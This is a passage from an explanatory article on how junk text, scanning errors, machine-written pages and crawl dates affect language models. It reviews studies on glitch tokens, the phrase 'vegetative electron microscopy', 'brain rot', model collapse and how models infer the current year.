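Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify the 0.5%. The vocabulary is strong evidence that OpenAI's tokenizer sample contained a lot of Chinese spam, but the amount, and how much of it the model was trained on, are guesses.

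### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Junk text can get into a model's output even if it has no token of its own. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", for example, is made up of ordinary words but describes a technique that doesn't exist. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two unrelated mistakes.

The first was in the digitising of two papers from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*, which were printed in two columns. In a 1959 paper, the left column has "vegetative cell wall" level with "electron microscopy" in the right one. Software that reads straight across the page joins the two. (Scanning errors also do more general damage to training text, which the next section covers.)

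The second mistake was probably a translation error. In Farsi, the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique. Papers by Iranian scientists used "vegetative electron microscopy" in English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019.

A Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a published paper and reported it in November 2022, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. By April 2025 it appeared in 22 papers on Google Scholar. The publisher Elsevier at first defended the wording in one of them as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction.

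Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models had learned the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently completed them with the phrase, whereas GPT-2 and BERT, an older Google model, did not. In GPT-3.5, the phrase was 2.2 times as likely as the next most likely continuation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it.

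The test shows that GPT-3 had learned to produce the phrase when given a snippet from the source. It doesn't show how often a model would use the phrase without that prompt, such as in a new paper about bacteria, because the snippet is a strong cue for memorised text. Chatbots may well have helped to spread the phrase in the 2020s, but they can't explain its first appearances in 2017 and 2019. One retracted paper containing the phrase matched an advertisement selling authorship, so some of the later cases could be copying between fraudulent papers.

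The researchers think the phrase most likely entered GPT-3 through Common Crawl, based on what is known about the models' training data. This is reasonable, since most of GPT-3's training mix came from Common Crawl and none of GPT-2's did. But GPT-3's mix also included books and more Reddit-linked pages, so the phrase could have come from those. GPT-3 was also far larger, so GPT-2 might have been trained on the phrase without memorising it. Finding the phrase in a Common Crawl archive would prove that it was available, but not that GPT-3 learned it there. Testing that would mean removing the matching pages and retraining the model, which only OpenAI could do.

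### Repairing the vocabulary, the text or the model

A new vocabulary removes the old glitch tokens but can introduce new ones, as GPT-4o's did. To prevent that, developers need to change how the tokenizer chooses its tokens, or at least clean the text sample it chooses them from. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) argues that checks for badly trained tokens should be a standard part of building a tokenizer.

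Chizhov and colleagues changed how the tokenizer chooses which pairs to merge. In the simplest version, their algorithm ranks each pair by F · log R, where F is the pair's frequency and R is the number of code projects that contain it. Since log 1 is 0, a string from a single project scores 0, however often it is repeated. If each web page counted as a source, the username "zyx" in the example above would score 7 × log 1 = 0 and would not get a token. The best version also multiplies by the number of programming languages. It reduced the confirmed under-trained tokens from 640 to 44 of the 646 candidates tested, and the tokenizer compressed new code slightly better than before.

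These were small models trained only on code. For ordinary text, much would depend on what counts as a source. The usernames from r/counting appear on many pages of one website, so they might be stopped only if each website, rather than each page, counted as a source.

Changing a model's vocabulary usually requires training a new model, because the embeddings are tied to the old tokens. In a finished model, a developer can delete the merge that creates a glitch token, so that the model receives the token's smaller pieces instead. Tang and colleagues found that this repaired 37% and 41% of glitch tokens in two models but broke 10% and 6% of the normal ones. Deleting the merge for "rastructure", for example, also stops the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure". They got better results by keeping the tokenizer unchanged and replacing each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same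 string, just before the text enters the model. By their broad definition, this repaired 85% of glitch tokens on average and left normal tokens untouched. On practical tasks with glitch tokens in the input, such as copying text and completing code, accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%.

None of this would help with "vegetative electron microscopy", because its tokens are fine. A developer could delete every document that contains the phrase before training the next model. As Snoswell and colleagues point out, that would also delete the articles that explain the mistake, and it works only for errors already noticed. Reading the columns of the old papers correctly would be a better fix because it would also remove every other false phrase from those pages, but the phrase would remain in papers that have since copied it.

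Retraining removes the phrase only if the model doesn't learn it again from the new data. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were trained after GPT-3, and both still completed the snippets with the same mistake.

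## Does low-quality text make a model worse?

A broken token or a nonsense phrase does damage only when it comes up. Junk might also weaken a model's knowledge or reasoning on unrelated subjects, depending on the kind of junk. Random characters do surprisingly little harm, while scanning errors do a lot. The effect of trivial posts and machine-written pages depends heavily on how much other text the model is trained on.

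### Random characters

A crawler sometimes saves a page with the wrong character encoding, which turns the text into gibberish. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) imitated this in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* by adding sequences of random tokens to OpenWebText and training models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on the result. The loss on clean text rose by only 0.2% with 5% random tokens and by about 1% with 20%. Part of this increase came from the noisy models being trained on less real text, since the gap shrank when the researchers compared models trained on the same amount of clean text.

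The mixture formula from earlier explains why the effect is so small. Random tokens are a separate source in the mixture, and their weight is close to zero when the prompt is ordinary English, because such a prompt almost never comes from that source. What the model has learned about continuing gibberish therefore hardly affects how it continues English. Ru and colleagues prove a version of this under the assumption that no opening occurs in both the clean text and the noise. They suggest that the same reasoning explains how one model can learn several languages without confusing them.

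They also warn that noise does hidden damage, lowering accuracy by about 1.5 points when the models' internal representations are used to classify texts. But their results give little support for this. With a simple classifier, average accuracy over four tests was 71.16% for the clean model and 71.26% for the one trained with 20% random tokens. The drop appeared only for a model trained on another kind of noise, with tokens drawn from a narrow range of the vocabulary. That model scored 69.78%, but it did as well as the clean one with a slightly more flexible classifier.

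This narrower kind of noise can also make training fail altogether. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, inserted random tokens inside documents, often drawing them from a very small set, much as a long hash code uses only digits and a few letters. They trained each model 20 times with different random starting points and counted how often the loss shot up and stayed up. This never happened on clean text. It happened more often when the noise used fewer distinct tokens, although it hardly mattered which tokens they were. Deeper models were much more vulnerable than wider ones. With only 5% noise, a 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters failed in three of its 20 runs.

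Those models lacked a normalisation step that helps stabilise training, so models that have it may be less fragile. A failed run is also hard to miss, so it wastes the developer's time and money but doesn't lead anyone to release a slightly worse model by mistake.

How much random noise harms a model also depends on what the model learned beforehand. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced some sequences in C4 with random tokens. Before this noisy pretraining, they gave some models a short warm-up on 65 million tokens of artificial sequences, which look random but follow hidden rules. With 15% noise, a 1-billion-parameter model with the warm-up needed 49% less text to match the final loss of one without it. A warm-up on purely random tokens had almost no effect.

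The warm-up also helped when the text was clean, so the 49% doesn't measure the harm that noise does, but the benefit grew with the amount of noise. Guo and colleagues looked at which earlier tokens the models relied on and found that ordinary models learn to use corrupted tokens to predict other corrupted tokens, which is wasted effort. Models that had the warm-up gradually did less of this.

### Scanning errors

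Scanning errors are more harmful because they damage the text the model is supposed to learn from. Levine and colleagues, who trained talkie on text from before 1931, show a scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* in which "lovely emerald green" has become "l^^ely e^merald ^reen". A model can't set the errors aside as a separate source, because they are in the same sentences as the story. The tokenizer also splits "e^merald" into pieces that have little to do with emeralds.

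The team trained models on the same old texts in three versions and averaged the results of 63 tests:

| Version of the text | Learning efficiency |
|---|---|
| Human transcription | 100% |
| Conventional scanning software, then simple search-and-replace cleaning | 68% |
| Conventional scanning software | 30% |

The announcement rounds the middle figure to 70%. It describes learning efficiency as the performance a model reaches for a given amount of computing but gives no formula, so it is unclear how much extra training would make up for the errors. The 30% also can't be compared directly with the 1% rise in loss from random tokens, because all of the scanned text could contain errors, whereas at least 80% of the text in the random-token experiment was clean. Simple cleaning recovered over half of the lost efficiency, which suggests that many of the errors follow patterns a program can find,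 such as stray symbols in the middle of words.

Newer scanning software, which uses AI models to read the page, makes fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts into old texts. For a historical corpus, these insertions are arguably worse than errors like "e^merald", because a search for odd symbols won't find them. The team is therefore developing its own scanning system.

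### Junk and the number of facts a model stores

Even clean text can make a model worse if it contains no useful information. To measure this effect, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Because the details were random, they knew exactly how many bits of information the biographies contained and could calculate how many a model had stored.

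Models trained without junk stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact occurred 1,000 times in training, often in different words, and about one bit when each fact occurred 100 times. When junk made up seven eighths of the training tokens and each useful fact still occurred 100 times, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without junk.

| Occurrences of each useful fact, with junk | Useful knowledge stored, compared with 100 occurrences and no junk |
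|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 300 | 33% |
| 600 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 77% |

A model trained on each fact 1,000 times among junk still stored less than one trained on each fact 100 times without junk. The damage is greatest for rare facts, which models already learn poorly. Facts that a corpus repeats constantly, like the capital of France, would hardly be affected.

The harm comes largely from the model's difficulty in telling useful text from junk. When Allen-Zhu and Li put the same special token in front of every useful biography, the loss at 100 occurrences shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of two. Nobody told the model what the token meant. They compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph, although a real corpus has millions of domains of mixed quality, and a perfect marker for useful text is a much easier clue. (A later section covers labels as a remedy.)

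This fits the results for random tokens, which a model can recognise as junk without any label. The size of the effect in a real corpus is less clear. Unlike the birthdays of invented people, real facts are connected, so a model can sometimes infer one from another.

### The "brain rot" study

"Brain rot" is slang for the mental decline that people blame on too much trivial online content. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether language models suffer something similar. They took four existing models and continued their pretraining on 1.22 million tokens of Twitter/X posts, repeating those posts three times. They then gave every model the same instruction tuning (post-training on example tasks) so that it would still follow instructions.

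The study used two definitions of junk. Under the engagement definition, junk posts were short (under 30 tokens) and popular (a score above 500), while control posts were long (over 100 tokens) and had not gone viral. Under the content definition, a GPT model classified conspiracy theories, clickbait, spam and boasting about one's lifestyle as junk, and accurate, thoughtful posts as the control.

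The best-known result concerns ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. As the share of junk by engagement rose from 0% to 100%, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, when told to reason step by step, fell from 72.1% to 57.2%. The same model's score for psychopathy on a personality test rose to 75.7. This table gives the results for Llama at every dose:

| Posts used for further training | Reasoning, engagement definition | Reasoning, content definition | Psychopathy, engagement definition | Psychopathy, content definition |
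|---|---|---|---|---|
| No posts | 77.2 | 77.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0% junk (control posts only) | 72.1 | 76.6 | 39.7 | 25.8 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 77.6 | 39.3 | 27.3 |
| 50% junk | 69.3 | 77.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 77.6 | 74.1 | 9.3 |
| 100% junk | 57.2 | 67.7 | 75.7 | 46.1 |

The model in the first row had the same instruction tuning as the others and differs only in not having been trained on the posts. Under the engagement definition, reasoning scores fell steadily as the share of junk rose, which is good evidence that the junk itself does harm. But 20% junk lowered the score by less than one point compared with the control posts. Under the content definition, there was no loss up to 80% junk, and the whole drop came between 80% and 100%.

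The personality results are much less convincing, because almost any further training on tweets seems to change the psychopathy score. Training on control posts alone raised it from 2.2 to 39.7, about half of the total rise. Replacing half of these posts with junk lowered the score to 29.4. Under the content definition, the model trained on 80% junk had the lowest score of the five trained on posts.

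A similar problem affects the reasoning score. Xing and colleagues also trained Llama on the same amount of web text from C4, and its reasoning accuracy fell from 77.2% to 66.6%. That is over half of the fall to 57.2% after training on junk tweets. A random sample of tweets gave 66.8%, so on this test typical tweets were no worse than web pages. Tweets did more damage on RULER, a test of finding information in long texts, where the score was 93.9 without further training, 90.3 after C4, 76.4 after random tweets and 71.0 after junk by engagement. The harm to long-context ability therefore seems to be specific to tweets, perhaps because they are so short.

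The other three models suffered far less. The table gives reasoning accuracy on ARC-Challenge:

| Model | No posts | Control posts, engagement definition | Junk posts, engagement definition | Control posts, content definition | Junk posts, content definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 88.6 | 86.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 43.3 | 38.1 | 31.4 | 41.3 | 41.0 |
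| Qwen 3 4B | 89.9 | 90.3 | 86.4 | 90.4 | 89.7 |

Junk by engagement did some harm in every case, but the drops of four to seven points were much smaller than 15. The jump in psychopathy did not recur. Qwen 2.5 7B's score rose from 0.5 to 1.1, while Qwen 3 4B's fell from 21.5 to 2.1. In a larger model, Llama 3 70B, junk reduced accuracy on ARC-Challenge without written reasoning by about five points. The researchers didn't report a control for that model, so the drop may partly be a general effect of further training.

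After training on junk posts, Llama gave most of its wrong answers without any reasoning, even though the prompt asked for it. A model just trained on thousands of very short posts might well learn to answer briefly. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on short posts regardless of popularity did less harm (65.7% accuracy, against 57.3% for popular short posts). Popularity isn't visible in the text, so it must be a proxy for something that is. The popular short posts were angrier and more negative than the controls, and they mentioned the writer more often, but the researchers haven't shown that any of these features caused the decline. They ruled out repetition, since the control posts contained more duplicates than the junk.

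### Does the damage last, and would it occur in pretraining?

Xing and colleagues tried to repair the Llama model in several ways. When the model criticised and revised its own answers, it made more mistakes. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the criticism, the model gradually stopped skipping its reasoning, but it then had a stronger model's help. Further training helped only partly. They increased the instruction tuning from 5,000 examples to 50,000, which contained nearly five times as many tokens as the junk, and separately trained the model on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4. The best repaired models remained 17.3 points below the original on reasoning and 9 points below on RULER, compared with 20.0 and 22.9 points before repair.

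They conclude that the damage is deeply internalised. But C4's failure to restore the model is weak evidence for this, because C4 on its own had lowered the reasoning score by 10.6 points. A developer repairing a real model would also use far more than 2.4 million tokens and probably include worked solutions.

These results matter in practice mainly for continued training. A company that updates a model with a small batch of recent social media posts can make it noticeably worse, especially if the update changes the parameters a lot. When the researchers cut the size of each training step to a tenth, the gap in RULER scores between models trained on junk posts and those trained on control posts shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. When they made the steps ten times larger, even training on the control posts sharply lowered the score, to 40.3.

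Xing and colleagues say they did not try to simulate pretraining from scratch, which is very different. Their 1.22 million tokens would be about one token in 4.5 million of Olmo 3's main pretraining run. In a full corpus, the same posts would also be mixed with books, code and other text. In the study they came at the end of training, where the Hubble experiments showed that text leaves a stronger trace. The small effect of 20% junk suggests that a modest share would do little harm to reasoning, but this is a guess, since nobody seems to have run the experiment from scratch. No independent group appears to have replicated the study either.

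### How machine-written text narrows a corpus

Machine-written pages are usually fluent and free of scanning errors, but they may be less varied than the human text they replace. That loss of variety could build up if each new model learns from the output of earlier ones.

Suppose that one human document in 1,000 is of some rare type, such as a recipe in a regional dialect. A model learns this proportion perfectly and then writes 1,000 documents, which become the whole corpus for the next model. The chance that none of them is a dialect recipe is

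(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

Rare types of document can disappear when models train on the output of earlier models. If each model trains on 1,000 documents from the one before and reproduces the proportions it saw, a type that starts as one in 1,000 documents has about a 37% chance of being gone after one round, 53% after two and 84% after ten. Once the type is gone, later models can't recover it because they have no examples to learn from. A type that starts as a tenth of the documents is practically certain to survive all ten rounds.

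Real corpora have billions of documents, so chance alone would eliminate only extremely rare types. Decoding can eliminate types that are much more common. If a model makes a single choice between a rare type and everything else, a temperature of 0.5 reduces a probability of one in 1,000 to about one in a million. A sample of 1,000 documents would then almost certainly miss that type.

Researchers call the resulting decline over generations of models "model collapse". According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), it is inevitable when models train only on synthetic text, meaning text that other models wrote. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a proof for an idealised case, in which each model only has to learn a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution from samples of the previous model's output:

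expected distance ≥ 1 − exp(−g²d / (128πn))

Here g is the number of generations, d is the effective number of dimensions and n is the size of the smallest sample. The distance is 0 when the last model still matches the original distribution and 1 when the two have nothing in common. For one dimension and samples of 1,000, the formula guarantees only that the distance is at least 0.00025 after ten generations. The decline could be much faster, but the proof doesn't show that it is.

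### The dispute about keeping human text

In practice, developers keep their human text, and researchers disagree about whether models still collapse when they do. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes both sides. In some studies, each new model trains on all the earlier text, human and synthetic, and error levels off instead of growing. But Dohmatob and colleagues proved that collapse persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data, and other researchers argue that accumulating text only delays it. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a version of the negative result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further.

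Part of the disagreement is about the word "collapse". A model that stops improving with more data is worse than it could have been, but it is still usable and hasn't collapsed in the sense of producing gibberish. *Context Collapse* accepts that careful accumulation of data can prevent catastrophic outcomes. So the 0.1% result and the levelling off can both be true.

The answer also depends on whether models' output is systematically narrower than their training text. If a model reproduces the frequency of dialect recipes correctly on average, keeping the old text in the corpus protects them well. Suppose instead that every model writes them half as often as they occur in its training text. After ten generations, simple arithmetic gives very different results for three ways of building the corpus:

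| Corpus for each new model | Frequency of the rare type, compared with human text |
|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 0.1% |
| All earlier text, plus an equal batch of new model output each time | 34% |
| Half fresh human text, half the previous model's output | 67% |

In the second row, the frequency keeps falling slowly because the original human text makes up a smaller share of the corpus with every generation, so accumulation only delays the loss. In the last row, the frequency has levelled off. *The Deterministic Horizon* notes that keeping even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference. That is true here too, but with 1% fresh human text the rare type would settle at only about 2% of its original frequency, so avoiding total loss is much easier than keeping a corpus varied.

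### How much of the web machines have written

People still add a lot of text to the web, but the share written by AI is growing quickly. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that about one in four crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. That share grew by 0.2 percentage points a year until February 2023, by 4.6 points a year until January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. These growth rates imply a share of roughly 11% in January 2025, just after the last crawl used for Olmo 3.

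The estimate relies on a program that detects AI text, with a statistical correction for its errors. It counts pages rather than words, and includes pages that a person wrote and a chatbot polished. It also describes pages before any filtering, so the machine-written share of a finished corpus could be quite different, particularly if the corpus includes many older crawls. People also choose which AI text to publish, which may keep some of the worst of it off the web. Today's web is therefore very different from the first row of the table above, though each year's new pages make it somewhat more similar.

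Machine translation is an older source of synthetic text, and the most detailed estimate is nearly three years old. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) examined 6.38 billion sentences that had a matching translation elsewhere on the web. Of these, 57.1% existed in at least three languages, which the researchers treat as a sign of machine translation, since few people would pay translators for so many versions. The percentage covers only sentences that had a translation, though it is often misread as a share of the whole web.

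The sentences that exist in many languages are also simpler. English sentences with a match in only one other language averaged 104 characters, compared with 60 for those in eight or more languages. In the ten languages with the least text in the dataset, a sentence existed in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most. *Position* (2026) argues that model collapse most threatens speakers of languages with little text, because their human writing is already rare in a mixed corpus and easily swamped. Developers who want to add more human text in these languages may have trouble finding any.

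## What year does a model take the present to be?

A corpus usually contains little about the last year or two before its training cutoff, the date after which it contains no text. This is one reason a model can be less up to date than its cutoff suggests. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on public information up to July 2025 but describes the model's knowledge as most extensive and reliable only up to January 2025. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the end of the training data for Claude Fable 5, whose knowledge of late 2025 is probably patchy for the same reason.

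### How text about a year accumulates

People keep writing about the events of a year for many years afterward. An election in 2021 produces news reports at the time, then analyses, court cases, Wikipedia edits, memoirs and passing mentions in articles about the next election. A corpus that ends in December 2021 has only the news reports.

Suppose people write 100 documents about each year during the year itself, 60 in the following year, 40 in the year after that, and 20 a year from then on. With these invented numbers, a corpus that ends in December 2024 contains:

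| Year the documents are about | Written in 2021 | Written in 2022 | Written in 2023 | Written in 2024 | Total | Total if all writing grows by 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 220 | 264 |
| 2022 | – | 100 | 60 | 40 | 200 | 276 |
| 2023 | – | – | 100 | 60 | 160 | 248 |
| 2024 | – | – | – | 100 | 100 | 173 |

The last column accounts for an opposing effect. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) point out in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* that web corpora contain more recent documents than old ones, because people publish more than they used to and also update old pages. Coverage of recent years can still be thin, since a document written in 2024 may well be about 2021. With 20% growth, the year with the most documents moves to 2022, but 2024 still has the fewest of the four.

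This matters most for facts that change. Suppose a company replaced its chief executive in January 2024, and every document about a year names that year's chief executive. Without growth, 100 of the 680 documents in the table, or 15%, name the new chief executive. A model that matches these proportions would name the predecessor 85% of the time when a question gives no date, and always under greedy decoding. If the developer collected the corpus a year later, the share naming the new chief executive would rise to 28% (260 of 920 documents), even though the company had not changed its chief executive again.

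### Why new crawls contain old pages

A recent crawl helps less than its date suggests because it can include old pages. If a page from 2014 is still online in 2024, the crawler can fetch it again, and the archive then gives it a 2024 date.

Combining many crawls favours old pages further. The 104 crawls that Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3 go back to mid-2013, so a page from early 2013 had up to 104 chances to be collected, while a page from the month of the last crawl had one at most. If each crawl independently had a 5% chance of collecting a given page, the old page would have a 99.5% chance of being collected at least once, and the new one 5%. Real crawls keep returning to the same well-connected sites, so the true gap is smaller. Deduplication removes the extra copies of the old page but doesn't add the new pages that the crawler never reached.

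Crawl dates are a poor guide to the age of the text. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve training sets, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, made by sorting FineWeb-Edu by crawl date. This ensures that a model never receives text from after its cutoff, but the 2020 set can still contain a lot of text from 2012. *TiMoE* (2025), which reports on models trained on similar slices, warns that the slices may underrepresent present-day knowledge for this reason.

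News is an exception, because the crawler usually fetches an article soon after publication. In *Infini-News* (2026), a collection of 1.3 billion articles from Common Crawl's news archive, the monthly counts by crawl date and by publication date typically differ by less than a million. But the number of articles per month began to drop in about mid-2023, when many publishers started blocking Common Crawl's crawler. The paper doesn't attribute the drop to blocking, but if blocking was the cause, it has further reduced the amount of text from recent years.

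### Dating a model's knowledge by perplexity

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, developed a way to tell which version of a source a model's training text mostly contained. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. Perplexity is lower when a model gives a text a higher probability, so the month with the lowest average perplexity, which they call the effective cutoff, is the one whose wording best matches what the model learned.

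For three models trained on The Pile, the lowest point was March 2020, the date of The Pile's copy of Wikipedia. For RedPajama, it was mid-2019, even though the corpus includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Over 80% of the versions of the same articles that the researchers found in RedPajama were from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, which had collected old versions of the articles over several years.

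Deduplication had missed many of these copies because they weren't identical. Some differed only in spacing or in the numbers of their citations. Removing a website doesn't solve this either. RefinedWeb excludes wikipedia.org, but a model trained only on it still matched the Wikipedia of around January 2020, because other sites had copied the articles.

The Pile's makers repeated their Wikipedia copy three times, which gave it more weight than the stray versions. A model trained on a deduplicated Pile lost the sharp low point at March 2020 and had an earlier effective cutoff. The two models differ mainly in deduplication, so this is good evidence that the number of copies from each date determines the result.

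An effective cutoff applies to one source, and different parts of a model's knowledge can have different cutoffs. *LLMLagBench* (2025) allows for this by asking questions about news events in chronological order and looking for every point where performance changes abruptly, rather than assuming there is only one.

### Llama 2 and the answers of 2019

Perplexity on old Wikipedia pages doesn't directly show what a model will answer. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) tested answers with 20,148 questions made from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. It scored a model's answers against the correct ones for each year separately, from 0 to 100, based on overlap in wording.

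Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, but its answers matched 2019 best. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, scored 17.2 against the answers for 2022. It scored 55.9 when an answer that was correct for any year counted, which means many of the answers marked wrong for 2022 were correct for another year.

The team then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers, without mentioning the year:

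| Version of Llama 2 70B | Score for 2021 | Score for 2022 | Score for any year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.8 | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompt mentions 2022 and gives five examples | 23.9 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned on 2022 answers | 23.7 | 27.9 | 55.4 |

Fine-tuning raised the score for 2022 by 62%. The score when an answer from any year counted as correct hardly changed, which suggests that the model had already stored many of the 2022 answers and now gave them more often. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages than the training questions, so the model couldn't repeat answers it had just learned. Neither fine-tuning on answers from random years nor ordinary post-training moved the model towards the present. Tülu 2, an assistant based on the same model, scored only 16.2 for 2022.

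A good prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning, but neither method brought the score for 2022 close to 55. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies towards six years, the copy for 2019 got the best score for its own year. They think this is because corpora contain too little text about the newest facts, but they couldn't check this for Llama 2, whose corpus is not public.

### The year in a model's grammar and the year it states

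Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), at Stanford University, compared two other ways to find a model's present in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*. One uses grammar. The researchers gave a model the words "In 1950 there", "In 1951 there" and so on up to 2050, and recorded the probability of each verb form that could come next. The tense-based year is the first year y for which

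P(was, were | "In y there") < P(is, are, will | "In y there")

The other measure is the stated year. The researchers asked for the current year in ten different ways, with greedy decoding, and averaged the answers.

Across 13 base models, the tense-based year was within 0.85 years of the pretraining cutoff on average. The table compares it with perplexity dating for six of them:

| Base model | End of pretraining data | Lowest perplexity on Wikipedia | Tense-based year |
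|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2020 |
| Falcon-RW-7B | Early 2023 | January 2020 | 2021 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | October 2018 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |

Perplexity dating was off by 2.71 years on average. Cheng and colleagues designed it to date a single source, and the Wikipedia text in these corpora really is old, so the error doesn't make it a bad method. The tense-based year also tends to be early. It fell before the cutoff year in eight of the 13 models, matched it in four and came after it in one.

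The tense-based year closely follows the training text. OLMo 2 had a second, smaller stage of pretraining on more carefully chosen documents. The researchers counted which verbs came directly after "In [year] there" in samples of the text from each stage. The counts switched from past to present or future tense at 2020 in the first stage and at 2024 in the second. The tense-based year moved from 2022 to 2024 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 2021 to 2023 for the 1-billion-parameter model.

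The year a model states forms later, during post-training. Before post-training, the smaller OLMo 2 model's answers averaged 2011 and varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning on example dialogues, the first step of post-training, it answered 2023 every time. The researchers then repeated this step with altered dialogues. When they removed every example containing a number of 1,000 or more, the model consistently answered 2021. When they added 200 to every year, it answered 2223. So training on answering questions makes the stated year consistent, and the years in the dialogues largely determine what it is.

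A model can reject the correct year if its training data ends earlier. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Gemini 3, which had no internet connection at the time, that the year was 2025. Its training data ended in 2024, and its replies accused him of trickery until it could look up the date. Developers can reduce this problem by putting the date in the model's hidden instructions, as Meta does with Llama 3.

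Van Adrichem and colleagues tested how much such an instruction changes. They trained a version of the smaller OLMo 2 model with a date in its instructions, then gave it each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250 in turn as the current year. The model stated the year it was given in 94.6% of cases, but its tense-based year matched in only 1.7%. The tense-based year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the model was given.

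They also tried fine-tuning on shifted years and directly editing the model's parameters. For two of the target years, the results were:

| Method | Stated year, target 1988 | Tense-based year, target 1988 | Stated year, target 2041 | Tense-based year, target 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year given in the instructions | 1988 | 2022 | 2041 | 2024 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 1988 | 2020 | 2041 | 2040 |
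| Edit aimed at the stated year | 1988 | 2023 | 2041 | 2020 |
| Edit aimed at the tense | 2023 | 1988 | 2023 | 2041 |

No method reliably shifted both measures of the model's present year. Fine-tuning came close when the target was 2041, but it matched the target exactly for only one of the eight years the researchers tried. When the target was 2223, the tense-based year stayed at 2022.

The 1.7% figure is for one small model, and the rate varies a lot among others. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B both stated the year in their instructions correctly every time, but the tense-based year matched that year in 1.1% of cases for the 9B model and 53.3% for the 27B model, the highest rate of any model. Model size didn't predict the rate well.

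### Why the grammar is more up to date than the facts

Llama 2's answers fitted a year well before its cutoff, while the year inferred from a model's verb tenses is usually close to the cutoff. These results come from different models, but van Adrichem and colleagues also tested the OLMo 2 models on 18 facts that change regularly, such as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, with three phrasings of each. The base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for 4% of the prompts, an outdated answer for 81%, and an invalid one for 15%. But the year inferred from the same models' verb tenses was 2023 or 2024.

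The training objective offers a likely explanation. The model's prediction for the word after "In 2023 there" depends on the mix of tenses in text about 2023, however little of that text there is. Before 2023, nearly everyone who mentioned that year wrote "will", and the past tense could become usual only once the year was over. A corpus that ends in December 2023 may contain few documents about 2023, but they can still lead the model to give most of the probability to present and future forms.

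A question about the latest Summer Olympics names no year, so conflicting text from many years influences the model's answer. Articles that call Rio de Janeiro the latest host accumulated for five years before the Tokyo games took place in 2021. This would also explain why mentioning 2022 in the prompt helped Llama 2 so much, since it gave more weight to text about that year.

The tense-based year doesn't seem to reflect a general record of which events have happened. When the prompt named an event instead of a year, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", the OLMo 2 models mostly continued in the past tense, although those games took place in 2026, after the models' cutoff. So the tense-based year is a good estimate of when a corpus ends, but it doesn't reliably indicate how recent a model's answers will be.

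Fine-tuning on dialogues changed the factual answers too. The OLMo 2 assistants refused to answer 54% of the prompts, but 25% of their responses were current.

### Dates in the training text

If answers from different years compete because the training text is undated, adding dates should help. Dhingra and colleagues call this problem "averaging." A model that learns from some articles that LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers and from others that he plays for the Lakers may end up with low confidence in both answers.

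They further trained T5, a Google model, on a million news articles from each year between 2010 and 2018. One version received a prefix such as "year: 2014" with each piece of text, and another received the same text without dates. They also trained nine separate models, one for each year. The test was to complete sentences such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for", where the right answer depends on the year:

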